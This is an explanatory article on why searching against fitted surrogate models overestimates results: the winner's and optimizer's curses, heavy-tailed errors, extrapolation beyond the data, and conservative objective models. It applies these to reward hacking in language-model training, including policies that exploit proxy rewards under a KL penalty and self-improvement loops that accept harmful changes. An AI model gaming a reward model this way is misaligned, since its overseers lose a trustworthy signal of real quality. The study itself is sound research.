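# Why optimizing against learned surrogates of intervention effects fails

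## Designing an intervention with a fitted model

A surrogate is a model fitted to past results that predicts what a proposed change to a system would do. People use it in place of a real test. Chemists fit surrogates to records of how earlier molecules behaved, optical engineers fit them to simulations of small devices, and AI developers fit them to human judgements of chatbot answers. A prediction takes almost no time or money, while a laboratory trial may take weeks, so people are tempted to search the predictions for the best proposal and test only that one.

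Proposals from such a search often do worse than predicted, and they can do worse than designs already in the records. Engineers who work from fixed datasets call this objective hacking. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, the usual names are reward hacking and overoptimization. The literature offers four explanations, which can all hold at once. The top-scoring proposal may rank first partly by luck. The search may end up far from any data. A neural network may react strongly to tiny, meaningless changes in its input. Finally, the surrogate may have captured what accompanies a good outcome instead of what causes it.

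### From past results to a new proposal

The *design* is what someone has to choose, such as a molecule. The *oracle* is the experiment, full simulation or human verdict that provides the real test of a design. An *intervention effect* is the change in outcome caused by acting on a system, which can differ from an observed association. For example, a falling barometer goes with rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather.

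Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the setting in which the designer has a fixed set of past results and can run no new tests during the search. The data are $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of a design and its measured outcome. The designer fits a surrogate $f_\phi$, usually a neural network, by choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make its average squared error on those pairs as small as possible:

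$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\phi(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Then comes *gradient ascent*. The gradient is the direction in which the predicted outcome rises fastest, and the designer moves the design a small step that way, over and over:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f_{\phi^*}(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the design after the last step is the proposal. Fitting and searching both use gradients, but to change different numbers. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) explains that, for optical hardware, training changes the surrogate's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a network, until its outputs match simulated or measured responses. The design stage then holds those weights fixed and adjusts the device.

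Fitting makes the surrogate's error small on average over the recorded designs, but the proposed design is usually not one of them. Gradient ascent raises the surrogate's score whether the predicted improvement is real or an error. A design's *over-prediction* is the amount by which the surrogate's score for it exceeds its true value.

Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, report that this plain version generally fails. They instead use a conservative surrogate, which is trained to give lower scores to designs the search would otherwise move towards. They also explain why a search could beat the best recorded design. If the outcome is a sum of separate contributions, one recorded design may have the best first part and another the best second part, and a search using a surrogate that has learned the sum can combine them. In their toy problem, where the outcome is $-x^2-y^2$, even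 the plain version finds a better point than any in the data.

Sometimes a designer wants a particular outcome rather than the largest one, such as an optical filter with a certain spectrum or a robot arm that reaches a certain spot. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, distinguish forward methods, which fit a surrogate and then optimize it, from backward methods, which learn a map from the wanted outcome to a design. A designer can also use a forward surrogate to search for a design whose predicted outcome matches the target. *Neural-adjoint method for the inverse design of all-dielectric metasurfaces* (2020) does this with gradients for patterned optical surfaces with 14 adjustable dimensions, with no guarantee that any geometry produces the target spectrum. In *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Metamaterial Modeling and Inverse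 Design* (2025), a software tool generates several candidates by this method and returns the one whose predicted spectrum is closest to the target, so the same surrogate is used both to generate the candidates and to score them.

*Exact inversion* means solving the fitted model for the design that yields a chosen output, as if the model had no error.

### Four cases

The same three roles appear in the laboratory and inside a language model.

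| Case | Design | Surrogate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule or device | Chemical structure or geometry | Model of past measurements or simulations | Experiment or full simulation |
| Steering vector | A vector to add to the activations, and its strength | Probe, mean difference or linear approximation | What the steered network actually writes |
| Weight edit | A small change to the network's weights | Simplified model of one layer, or results on a few prompts | The edited network's behaviour on all prompts |
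| Policy | A language model's way of responding | Reward model | Human judgement of the responses |

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers compute long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the text so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the representation passed from layer to layer the *residual stream*, and describes steering as shifting it along a chosen vector without changing the weights. The remaining layers then process the shifted state. A weight edit changes the weights themselves, so it remains in place for every later prompt. Some methods compute the change in closed form by solving a linear model of a single layer.

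In the last row, the *policy* is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The surrogate is a reward model, which developers fit to people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$, where $r$ is the score the reward model has to learn. The learned score is the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* comes from a better judge. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier experiments used a second, fixed reward model as the gold judge instead of human annotators.

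Optimizing a policy moves it away from the model it started as, and the usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence*. For an original distribution $\pi_0$ and a new one $\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all responses $y$. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that training methods that alter the weights typically use up far more KL divergence than sampling several answers and keeping the best-scoring one.

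### When the real test is cheap

Nobody can synthesize a molecule in a second, but anyone who has a network's weights can add a vector to its activations and see what comes out. For one prompt the intervention effect is directly measurable. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, define it for a single neuron with activation $a$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta)=f(x \mid a \leftarrow a+\delta)-f(x)$$

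where $f(x)$ is the network's score for the correct next token on prompt $x$, and $\delta$ is what the researcher adds to the neuron. Two runs of the network give the answer. Surrogates come back in because one answer is rarely enough.

Testing $N$ components separately takes $N$ runs for every prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out. A linear approximation gives all $N$ estimates from one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to every activation at once. The estimate for each neuron is its gradient times $\delta$. This method, called *attribution patching*, stands in for the direct test, which swaps in an activation from another input and measures the change in output. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calls the direct test the gold standard.

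A linear surrogate ignores curvature, which can matter once an intervention is large enough to be useful. Ernst and colleagues used a surrogate to rank neurons by estimated effect in a small Llama model translating English words into French. They sampled neurons from the top 16 and ran the real intervention. Some of them lowered the score for the correct word, the opposite of what the surrogate predicted. The surrogate already used a steadier version of the raw gradient, so gradient noise alone does not explain the failure. The test covered one task in one model and did not measure how common such neurons are.

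Steering vectors depend on a surrogate in a less obvious way. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build them by two standard methods, each using 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not. One method takes the *mean difference*, the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second. The other trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that tells the groups apart from their activations, and uses its weights as the vector. Both methods use only activations that occur without any intervention, so the researcher is assuming that moving activations in the vector's direction will change the behaviour.

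The choice of prompts also matters. Fan and colleagues steered towards 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts, and the steering strength that worked varied with both the prompt and the concept. Success on a sample of prompts is therefore an estimate of success in general, so someone who tunes a vector on that sample is optimizing a surrogate even though every result comes from actually running the model.

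Fan and colleagues had 1.4 million steered responses to evaluate, too many for people to read, so they used a language model to label each one as under-steered, successful or over-steered. On 600 random responses, its labels agreed well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, random responses are an easier test than responses selected because the model labelled them successful. To avoid generating whole responses, Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the label from activations at the first few tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored around 0.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

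### Exact inversion with two knobs

Suppose a machine has two knobs, each of which controls its own outcome. Turning the first by one unit raises its outcome by 1, and turning the second by one unit raises its outcome by 0.1. The designer does not know these effects and estimates them as 0.92 and 0.02, both 0.08 too low. The target outcomes are 1 and 0.1.

Exact inversion divides each target by its estimated effect, which sets the first knob to $1/0.92 \approx 1.09$ and the second to $0.1/0.02 = 5$. The surrogate predicts that both outcomes will match their targets exactly. The actual outcomes are 1.09 and 0.5, which are 9% and 400% too high.

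The two estimates were wrong by the same amount, but the relative misses differed because the designer divided the target by each estimate. With true effect $a$ and estimate $\hat a$, the real outcome is the target times $a/\hat a$, so the relative miss is $(a-\hat a)/\hat a$, which is 0.08 over 0.92 for one knob and 0.08 over 0.02 for the other. Overestimates do less harm. Had both estimates been 0.08 too high, the outcomes would have been 7% and 44% too low. But had the estimate of the weak effect been 0.12 too low, it would have been −0.02, and the designer would have turned the knob five units the wrong way.

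The perfect predicted score carries no information about any of this. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), which concerns laser pulses for fusion experiments, has a short derivation that shows why. Write $S(x)$ for the surrogate's prediction, $L(x)$ for the result of the full simulation and $m$ for the wanted outcome. Then

$$L(x)-m = \bigl(S(x)-m\bigr)-\bigl(S(x)-L(x)\bigr)$$

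Exact inversion makes the first bracket zero, so the real miss is exactly as large as the surrogate's error at the chosen design. For the weak knob, the error is 0.08 per unit and the inversion moves the knob five units, which gives the miss of 0.4.

Real systems seldom have one knob per outcome, but the same arithmetic applies to any linear surrogate. The singular value decomposition rewrites the surrogate's matrix as a set of independent knobs, each a combination of inputs that moves one combination of outputs. The strengths of these knobs are the matrix's *singular values*.

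*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) gives an industrial example, a distillation column that separates a mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. An operator sets two flows to control the two compositions. Shifting both compositions in the same direction is easy, with a gain of 1.972, but making both products purer at once is hard, with a gain of 0.0139. The paper simulates a controller that inverts the model to change the top composition by 1 and the bottom by 0. The response is smooth when the flows are exact, but when one flow change is 20% too large and the other 20% too small, both compositions reach about 6 before they settle.

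They settle only because the controller keeps measuring and correcting. On the same linear model, a single uncorrected move with those errors would bring them to about 15 and 17. The errors here occur in carrying out the design rather than in estimating the effects, but dividing by a small number again amplifies them. The inverse calls for changes of about 40 units in both flows, whose effects almost cancel. With the errors, the changes become about 48 and 32 units, and the 16-unit difference pushes the column in the direction where it is most sensitive.

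### Damping

The usual remedy is *damping*, which statisticians know as ridge regularization. Instead of demanding an exact hit, the designer also pays a price for large settings. For one knob at setting $z$ with target $t$, the quantity to minimize is

$$(\hat a z - t)^2 + \lambda^2 z^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z=\frac{\hat a}{\hat a^2+\lambda^2}\,t$$

The number $\lambda^2$ is the ridge penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, so that $\lambda = 0.1$, the two knobs come out as follows.

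| | Strong knob | Weak knob |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 0.1 |
| Estimated effect | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Target | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exact inversion: setting | 1.09 | 5 |
| Exact inversion: real outcome | 1.09 | 0.5 |
| Ridge penalty 0.01: setting | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Ridge penalty 0.01: real outcome | 1.07 | 0.019 |

Damping barely changes how far the strong knob is turned, but it reduces the turn of the weak knob by a factor of 26. Buss (2009), in *Introduction to Inverse Kinematics with Jacobian Transpose, Pseudoinverse and Damped Least Squares*, explains this by comparing the two multipliers. Exact inversion multiplies the target by $1/\hat a$, which grows without limit as the estimated effect shrinks. The damped multiplier is close to $1/\hat a$ when $\hat a$ is much larger than $\lambda$, but it falls to zero as $\hat a$ does. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it never exceeds 5, while exact inversion used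 a multiplier of 50 for the weak knob. Limiting the multiplier for small estimated effects makes sense because an estimate smaller than its likely error is a poor guide to how far to turn the knob, or even which way.

The drawback is that the weak knob now undershoots its target by 81%. The absolute miss shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08, but a designer who needed that second outcome still doesn't get it. Bad estimation is only part of the cause, because the same penalty would deliver only half of the second target even if the true effects were known. Buss found the same trade-off in simulated jointed figures reaching for moving targets. Undamped inversion worked very poorly whenever a target was out of reach. The damping that gave the smallest average error still left a lot of shaking, so he increased it further and accepted less accurate tracking.

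A damped setting is at least safe to try. If the designer can run one real test, turning the weak knob to 0.19 and measuring a result of 0.019 shows that the knob's effect is 0.1 per unit, not 0.02, and the designer can use that to get the next setting right.

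## First explanation: the top-scoring choice is partly lucky

In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico that they had bought at auction. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their argument. A tract holds the same oil whoever buys it, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overestimated.

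In one experiment Thaler describes, business students bid for jars worth $8 each. Their guesses of the jars' value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The oil records are harder to interpret. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that companies lost about $192,000 per lease on 1,223 Gulf leases. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, calculated that the companies made money, but still found that 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

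Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a single decision-maker with no rivals has the same problem. Suppose a surrogate's errors average zero for every design. The design it ranks first will still tend to fall short of its score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Write $s$ for a design's score and $v$ for its true value, and let $k$ be the top-scoring design and $m$ the one that is really best. Then $s_k \ge s_m$ and $v_k \le v_m$, so

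$$s_k - v_k \;\ge\; s_m - v_m$$

The right-hand side is the error on the best design. It averages zero because the scores do not affect which design is best. The over-prediction on the left therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the surrogate might rank the wrong design first.

The effect is strongest when the options are close in value. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The average shortfall drops to 0.54 if neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 if they differ by three. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

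### A thousand candidates

Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidate molecules follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages $\sqrt 2 \times 3.24 \approx 4.58$.

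Half of that is luck. The true value and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The top-scoring molecule therefore averages a true value of 2.29 and an over-prediction of 2.29.

If true values have standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and errors have standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$, the expected true value of a design with score $s$ is

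$$E[v \mid s] = h\,s, \qquad h=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

The average over-prediction for the top-scoring choice is then $(1-h)\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}\;\kappa_N$, where $\kappa_N$ is the average largest value among $N$ standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best.

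| Candidates | Average top score | Average true value of the top scorer | Average best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Over-prediction grows slowly as the pool grows because large normal errors are rare. The chance of a standard normal draw above $z$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. The largest of $N$ draws lies near the level that about one draw in $N$ exceeds, so $e^{-z^2/2}\approx 1/N$ and $z \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$. This approximation is accurate only for very large pools. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true average of the largest draw is 1.03.

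The square root of the logarithm is nonetheless the right growth rate. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected over-prediction at the *champion*, the top-ranked of $N$ candidates, is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. They also construct cases where it grows at that rate.

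### Portfolios

Investors met a version of this problem when they began choosing portfolios by computer. *Mean-variance optimization* seeks the best trade-off between a portfolio's expected return and its variance, a measure of risk. The investor estimates each asset's expected return and the matrix of variances and covariances. With no other constraints, the best holdings are proportional to the inverse of that matrix times the expected returns. *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989) argued that the procedure tends to maximize the effects of errors in the estimates, and that the result can be worse than dividing the money equally among the assets.

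If two assets are equally risky, have a correlation of 0.98 and both have a true average return of 5% a year, the right choice is to split the money evenly. But if the investor estimates the returns as 5.1% and 4.9%, the formula puts 149% of the money into the first asset and −49% into the second, which means selling the second short to buy more of the first. Because the two assets move almost together, the difference between their returns has a very small variance, and the inversion divides by that small number, as it did with the weak knob. The predicted return is 5.2%, which is 0.2 points too high, although each estimate was off by only 0.1 points.

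How much this matters is disputed. Michaud (2019), commenting on a 2006 paper by Kritzman, reports that Kritzman dismissed "error maximization" as hype. The two-asset case partly supports that view, because the lopsided portfolio's true return is still 5% and its standard deviation is only 2% higher than the even split's. Large errors in the holdings did little harm because the assets were nearly interchangeable. In the distillation column, by contrast, the inverse magnified errors in a direction to which the product was highly sensitive.

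### Shrinkage

The standard correction is to discount each score towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the example with 1,000 molecules, $h$ is one half, so a score of 4.58 becomes a forecast of 2.29, which is right on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version, in which the decision-maker starts with a *prior*, the distribution of true values before any scores come in, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each score. The forecast is then the average true value of designs with that evidence. Choosing the highest forecast adds no bias, because the choice uses only evidence that the forecasts already reflect.

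Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if all the scores are equally noisy and share the same prior, but it can change the choice when some scores are noisier. With the same prior as before, a score of 4 with an error standard deviation of 1.5 shrinks to 1.23, while a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 2.4, so the second design is the better choice.

The correction depends on the prior. Someone who assumed that the 1,000 molecules' true values had a standard deviation of 2, when it was really 1, would use $h = 0.8$ and forecast 3.67 for the champion instead of 2.29. The larger the assumed standard deviation, the closer the correction gets to zero. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. Their method had less bias than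 existing ones in simulations and on real experiments at Meta.

Hu and Tang estimated the prior from the data. They used language models to generate four rewrites of an instruction at a time, then scored each rewrite on a small set of questions and again on a much larger set. They measured how widely the small-set scores varied, subtracted the part that noise would explain, and treated the rest as real variation. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage brought this average error to within 0.6 points of zero, although estimates from single runs were imprecise. The normal model also gave the scores too much weight where the real effects had heavy tails.

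A designer can avoid priors by choosing with one set of estimates and forecasting with another. If the second set is independent of the first and unbiased, the forecast for the chosen design is unbiased too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a surrogate trained on separate data may not meet both conditions. Developers often *regularize* a model, which pulls its predictions towards zero where data are thin, so two models trained on different halves of the same records can share the resulting bias.

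Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. A published method based on a fitted model still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Shrinking estimates to correct for random noise will not remove bias that a second model repeats, because that bias is not luck. A real test of the top-scoring choice, which Ma and Zhao recommend, avoids this problem.

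### Disappointment without decline

*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two losses: the overstatement of the chosen option's value, and the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. Among the 1,000 molecules, the overstatement averages 2.29 and the regret 0.95. Shrinkage corrects the overstatement but not the regret, because the designer still picks the same molecule when the scores are equally noisy.

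Neither loss means that searching harder makes the chosen molecule worse. In the normal example, the expected true value is always half the score, so a higher top score means a better molecule on average. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the top scorer's expected true value from 2.29 to 3.44. This kind of luck explains why results fall short of predictions, but it doesn't explain why true value would fall as optimization continues, as it has in some experiments with reward models.

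Repeated selection is a partial exception. Suppose a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, all slightly harmful, and accepts any change that scores better than the current version on a fresh set of questions. Some will pass by luck, and Hu and Tang prove that the system then gets steadily worse while every accepted change looks like an improvement. In their experiments, most proposals after the first were harmful. Some exploratory runs declined, but this did not recur in their preregistered study, which reused the same questions throughout each run.

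### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the true values are still standard normal, but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a heavy tail. A design can score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is about 72 billion times as likely as the second when the errors are standard normal, but the second is about 20,000 times as likely as the first when they follow the t-distribution.

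Here is the expected true value at several scores, compared with what normal errors of the same variance would give.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed errors and 1,000 candidates, the top score is typically around 12, far above the point where the expected true value begins to fall. Someone who knew the shape of both distributions could still correct the scores by shrinkage, but the correction would now rank a score of 3 above a score of 10.

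Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that true value and error are independent, the average true value is finite, the error has a heavy tail in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the designs that reach it returns to the average for all designs. If instead the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

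The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true value's. If true values and errors followed the same heavy-tailed distribution, each would still account for half of any score, as in the normal example. The name refers to *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the expected true value falls to the average, but no lower, so selection ends up achieving nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also link the outcome to the error's tail. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

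### When a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually penalize it for moving away from the original model. Training maximizes the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a policy close to the original will stay where the reward model is accurate.

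Kwa and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the original model's proxy rewards follow the same Student's t-distribution. A new policy could behave almost exactly like the original but give a response with a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred. That raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead one response in 100,000 had a reward above a million, the average would rise by at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003. The more extreme the responses, the more rarely the policy can give them for the same gain, and the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 17.

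The theorem assumes that the model builds text one token at a time and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which fits chatbot training well. It also assumes that the original model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, while true value has a light tail. It doesn't require true value and error to be independent. Under these conditions, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the original model, and essentially no more true value. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. They can't exist if the proxy reward has an upper limit.

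Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. They could not search every sequence, but the evidence suggests the tails are light, so heavy-tailed luck probably does not explain the declines other researchers had measured.

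They suggest that error and true value are not independent. Selection can then fail even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. In one example, true values are standard normal, but the surrogate makes errors only on designs with true values between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre designs, so the expected true value stays at or below about 1 however high the score.

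Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which true value falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits how far a policy can exploit extreme rewards. Its guarantee covers some heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as Student's t.

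The size of the errors can also depend on how unusual a design is. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design aircraft wings, applies the optimizer's curse to its own surrogate. It notes that the errors vary most away from the training data, which is where optimization pushes the designs.

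## Second explanation: the search leaves the data

With normally distributed errors, a longer search still finds better designs on average, even though the surrogate's predictions for them are too optimistic. Researchers in offline model-based optimization, who design from a fixed set of past results, usually explain failures differently, and in their explanation a longer search can lead to worse designs. A surrogate is fairly accurate near the designs it was trained on. The search moves away from those designs because predicted scores are higher elsewhere, and training does not constrain the surrogate's predictions there.

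Two surrogates can match every record equally well and still differ by any amount outside the data. Which one the designer gets depends on the kind of model and, for a neural network, on its random starting weights. The search moves toward regions where the surrogate's predictions are too high, and it may miss good interventions in regions where they are too low.

Leaving the data usually leads to worse designs because most possible designs are poor. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Design-Bench* by drawing 3,200 random designs for each of several test problems, and these scored lower as a group than the recorded designs. Even a small change can ruin a good design. In a simulated four-legged robot, slightly turning one leg ruined the robot's performance.

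### One run, step by step

Suppose the true outcome of a setting $x$ is $4x-x^2$, which peaks at 4 when $x=2$. The designer doesn't know this and has only three records, in which settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave outcomes of 0, 1.75 and 3. The straight line that fits them best is $0.08+3x$. It comes within 0.17 of every record, so it looks like a good surrogate.

The line's gradient is 3 everywhere. With a step size $\eta$ of 1/6, each step of gradient ascent raises the setting by 0.5. The search starts from the best record.

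| Step | Setting | Predicted outcome | True outcome | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.08 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.58 | 3.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.08 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.58 | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.08 | 3 | 6.08 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.58 | 1.75 | 8.83 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.08 | 0 | 12.08 |

The first two steps improve the true outcome, although both settings lie outside the data. The third step makes it worse, and by the sixth it is as bad as in the worst record. The designer doesn't see this decline, because the predicted outcome rises by 1.5 at every step. The records contain no noise, so the failure isn't due to chance.

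A neural network can fit curves that a linear model can't, but it learns to curve only where the data require it. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which make the network a set of linear pieces joined together. Far enough out in any direction, the network's predictions follow a straight line.

The same rise and fall appears in real problems. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, plotted the true score after every step of plain gradient ascent. The score was good if someone picked the right number of steps by hand, but it soon fell after that. In practice nobody can pick that number, because finding the peak requires the oracle. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, add that errors build up. Each step starts where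 the previous one ended, so an error moves the search to points where the surrogate is even less reliable.

### Conservative Objective Models

The 2021 paper sets out how to train a conservative surrogate. The method, known as COMs, uses the surrogate's own gradients to find the designs that need lower scores. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded designs.
2. From each one, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate as it currently stands. The end points are the *adversarial designs*. Nobody measures them.
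3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to fit the records, lower the scores of the adversarial designs and raise the scores of the recorded ones.

The surrogate has now changed, so the next round of ascent leads somewhere else and turns up new adversarial designs. In symbols, if $D$ is the set of records and $A$ the current set of adversarial designs, each adjustment reduces

$$\tfrac12\,\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl(f_\phi(x)-y\bigr)^2+\alpha\Bigl(\underset{A}{\mathrm{mean}}\,f_\phi(x)-\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\,f_\phi(x)\Bigr)$$

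The first term is the ordinary fitting loss, and the second is the penalty, with strength $\alpha$. Without the term for recorded designs, training could reduce the penalty by lowering every score, including those of designs with known outcomes. With that term included, the bracket depends only on the gap between the scores of adversarial and recorded designs, so shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't change it.

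After training, the designer runs ordinary gradient ascent from the best record and takes the last point. This search also runs for 50 steps, so it should stay within the region where training has corrected the surrogate.

In the three-record example, if the surrogate is still a straight line and every search takes six steps, training settles on a slope of $3/(1+6\alpha)$.

| $\alpha$ | Slope | Final setting | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
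|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 12.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 2.88 | 6.04 | 3.23 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 3.67 |

All three positive values of $\alpha$ lead to a better setting than the best record. A weak penalty still lets the search overshoot, and a strong one stops it too early. The value 1/3 happens to be perfect, but the designer can't know that because the last column is hidden from them. The penalty also makes the line fit the records worse. With $\alpha$ at 1/3, the line predicts 2.08 for the record whose outcome was 3. A network can more easily fit the records and still curve downward beyond them.

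Trabucco and colleagues avoid choosing $\alpha$ for each problem by limiting how far the average adversarial score may exceed the average recorded one and adjusting $\alpha$ during training to enforce the limit. They first rescale outcomes to a standard deviation of 1, which lets them use a limit of 0.5 for every problem with continuous designs and 2 for every problem with discrete ones.

They also prove that, under three assumptions, the surrogate's average score for the designs that ascent reaches is no higher than their average true value. The assumptions are that the true outcome changes only gradually with the design, that $\alpha$ is large enough, and that a standard simplified model of neural networks holds. Individual designs can still have inflated scores. The result also doesn't guarantee that the search finds better designs, since a surrogate that gives a terrible score to everything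 except the records would satisfy it while keeping the search at the records.

Beckham and Pal, whose work Kim and colleagues review, noticed that the penalty has the same form as one used to train models to recognize typical data. On this reading, the score from COMs combines how good a design is with how typical it is. Beckham and Pal propose using a separate network for each.

### How plain gradient ascent really does

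Design-Bench has eight problems, each with a fixed dataset and an oracle that a method may not use until the end. Each method proposes 128 designs, the oracle scores them all, and the method's result is the best score, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 equals the best outcome in the full dataset, and for most problems the benchmark hides the top part of that dataset from the method.

| Problem | What the designer chooses | Records | Best record | Plain ascent | COMs |
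|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecule | 1,093 | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| NAS | Layers of an image classifier | 1,771 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
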